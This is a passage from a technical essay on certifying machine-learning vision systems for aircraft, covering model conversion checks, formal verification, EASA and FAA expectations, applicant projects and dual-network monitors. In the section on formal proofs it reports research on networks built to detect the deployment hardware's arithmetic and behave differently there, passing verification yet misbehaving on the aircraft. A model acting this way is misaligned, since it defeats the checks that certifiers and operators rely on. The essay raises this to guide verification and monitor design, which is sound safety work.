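The slow speed seems manageable. The requirements for the hypothetical runway-sign system allow 100 milliseconds per image. At that rate, one onboard computer could process 300,000 images in about eight hours and 30 million in about five weeks, so collecting and labelling the images would take much longer than processing them.

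Cima and colleagues combine the two approaches in a four-step strategy:

1. Do any optimisation that requires more training, such as removing weights, during the original training.
2. Evaluate the trained model and study how it behaved during training.
3. Measure the effect of the conversion, mainly so that the team can trace the flying model back to the trained one.
4. On the onboard computer, verify every property that the earlier steps could not establish with enough confidence.

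They would still have the team compare the errors on the two machines. A large difference could be a sign of a bad conversion or of weights that had adapted to a faulty kernel.

EASA's concept paper has a similar objective, LM-06. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must document every transformation between the training and inference environments and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the onboard platform or the development environment, they must determine which objectives to reassess.

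LM-06 compares the converted model with the trained one. If a wrong gradient has damaged the trained model, a perfect conversion will preserve the damage and still meet the objective. The team can find the damage only by comparing the model's outputs with the correct answers.

### Proofs about the finished network

A formal verifier can check every input in a range instead of a sample. Typically, it takes one image and tries to prove that no pixel change within a stated limit will alter the network's classification. The proof applies to the finished weights, so it holds regardless of how the stack produced them.

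Engineers have applied formal verification to small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. But Durand and colleagues found formal verifiers too slow and too limited for the networks used in real aerospace vision systems. Also, a proof about small changes to one photograph of a runway sign does not apply to a photograph of a different sign. A proof for all runway signs would need a mathematical definition of what they look like, which nobody has.

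Rounding leaves another gap, which a tiny invented network can illustrate:

h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000)

y = h − 100,000,000

The aircraft brakes if y is greater than 0.5. Over the real numbers, y equals x for any positive x, so a verifier can prove that the aircraft brakes for every x from 1 to 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 or 2 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so y = 0 and the aircraft does not brake.

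Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this gap affects image networks too. They found altered images that the running network misclassified, even though a verifier had effectively declared them safe. They also built a network that made a second verifier give a wrong result.

Verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations can still be wrong about a deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that these verifiers bound the network's exact output, while the output in service also depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect these features of the machine and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Such a network could pass every test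 on the developer's GPU and misbehave on the aircraft's computer.

Szász and colleagues designed those networks to deceive. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to a threshold, so the proof can include a margin larger than the worst rounding error. A team could also avoid errors that depend on the order of addition by running the network in whole-number arithmetic and proving the property for that version.

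### What EASA and the FAA want to see

EASA's learning assurance covers the whole process, from collecting data to installing the model. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This can be reconciled with its preference for relying as little as possible on the training environment if one separates the data from the training hardware and software. The data determine what the network should learn, and the tests depend on data as well, so an applicant always needs evidence about the data. The GPUs and PyTorch are only a means of finding the weights.

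The FAA is closer to the search-and-check argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft standard ED-324 concentrates on development processes instead of evaluating the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to address:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both within and outside the intended operating conditions
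- expected error in use, as a statistical measure
- level of confidence in the model's output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

The FAA expects applicants to turn these into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them. Only the last is mainly about development, and it concerns data rather than training tools.

A technical report for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues also starts from what a system must achieve. It presents a safety case as an argument from explicit premises, using the example of an AI system that aligns aircraft with the runway.

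### What applicants have done

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the Level D system that suggests altitudes to pilots, is the clearest example of a completed agreement with a regulator. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports a panel discussion in which Kyle Ford of Collins said the company worked with the FAA for over a year, mainly to test the certification path. Ford said Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, not by how engineers chose to build it.

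The FAA recorded the agreed method in an approved issue paper, a document that resolves a new certification question for a particular project. Approving the issue paper did not itself approve the equipment. Collins had to describe its training tools and settings, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no requirement to qualify the tools.

This network is unusually well suited to testing because it replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Engineers could in principle use that algorithm to generate correct answers for millions of test cases without human labelling. They could not do this for a network that recognises runway signs in photographs, because no such algorithm exists for that task.

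Daedalean's system for detecting other aircraft would be a harder test. In its old online roadmap, Daedalean said it had applied for approval in December 2021 and planned to certify the system at Level C in 2023. Later forecasts moved the date. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun first, then traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026.

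As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor Daedalean appears to have announced such an approval. EASA's September conference paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research among its recent AI work, but no certified product. So there is no public example of how EASA treats training tools in a completed Level C project.

The most detailed Level C example is a research study, *Runway Sign Classifier*, in which Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues extended the Level D system into one that could warn the crew or brake the aircraft. They used two different networks to do the same job and a monitor to compare their answers, an approach from *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). They argue that this design lets the whole system reach Level C while each network needs to meet only Level D.

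| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, with a 19-layer core | Faster R-CNN, with a 50-layer core |
| Training framework | MATLAB | PyTorch |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One person or group | A different person or group |

The researchers analysed 23 certification objectives. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final code. They justified the other five, including traceability and test coverage, by citing the two networks and the monitor.

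Dmitriev and colleagues describe no qualification of MATLAB or PyTorch. In their earlier Level D method, they place training at the system level and give the finished model to the software team as a set of requirements. Because the training framework then produces requirements rather than airborne software, it seems to fall largely outside the tool rules in DO-178C. A certifier could object that this only changes what the model is called, since the same weights still end up in the aircraft.

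The four projects treated their training tools as follows:

| Project | Level | Status | Training tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise altitude function | D | FAA approved the issue paper | Described to the FAA, with settings |
| Runway-sign system with one network | D | Research | Named, with settings |
| Runway-sign system with two networks | C | Research | Two different frameworks |
| Xwing runway detector | C | Supported an application to the FAA in 2023 | Versions and hardware recorded |

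### Are two models trained on one stack independent?

The monitor in the Level C study compares the type and position of the signs that the two networks report. For position, it divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and marks the output as invalid if the result is below 0.32. For example, two boxes 40 pixels wide and 20 high, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, overlap by 400 square pixels and cover 1,200 in total. The result is 0.33, so they just pass. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more errors but suppress more correct outputs.

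The monitor can detect an error only if the two networks' outputs differ. Suppose each network misses 1% of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign once in 10,000 images. Now suppose the team trained both networks on a stack with a fault that stops both from detecting frosted signs, which appear in 30 of every 10,000 images. Joint misses are then about 30 times as common as the calculation predicts, and the monitor does nothing about them because both networks report no sign.

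Using two frameworks reduces this risk, but both may rely on the same lower-level software and hardware. On an NVIDIA GPU, MATLAB and PyTorch both normally use cuDNN for convolutions and need NVIDIA's driver. Dmitriev and colleagues require different network designs, data, programming languages, developers and onboard hardware, but their requirements do not mention the GPUs or kernel libraries used for training. A team could also cheaply train one network on NVIDIA hardware and the other on AMD hardware or a CPU.

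Separate stacks would not make the networks fully independent. Thick fog makes a sign hard for any network to recognise, and two developers may both leave the same kind of sign out of their training data. The team can measure how often the networks fail together by counting the images that both get wrong. But to show directly that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a joint miss, as many as it would need to show the same miss rate for a single network. Using two networks reduces the number of tests only if the team can justify assuming that their errors are independent.

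A monitor that contains no neural network avoids the shared training stack. In the system Durand and colleagues describe, conventional software checks whether the detected runway has a plausible shape, whether it is the expected one and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. Other parts of the aircraft compare the result with satellite navigation and radio landing guidance. These checks can catch a bad output whether it comes from a wrong gradient, poor data or an unusual view.

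The runway-sign team could do something similar with an airport map and the aircraft's position. If the map shows a sign ahead and the detector reports none, the system could warn the pilots. For temporary signs missing from the map, the team would still depend on the network and its tests.
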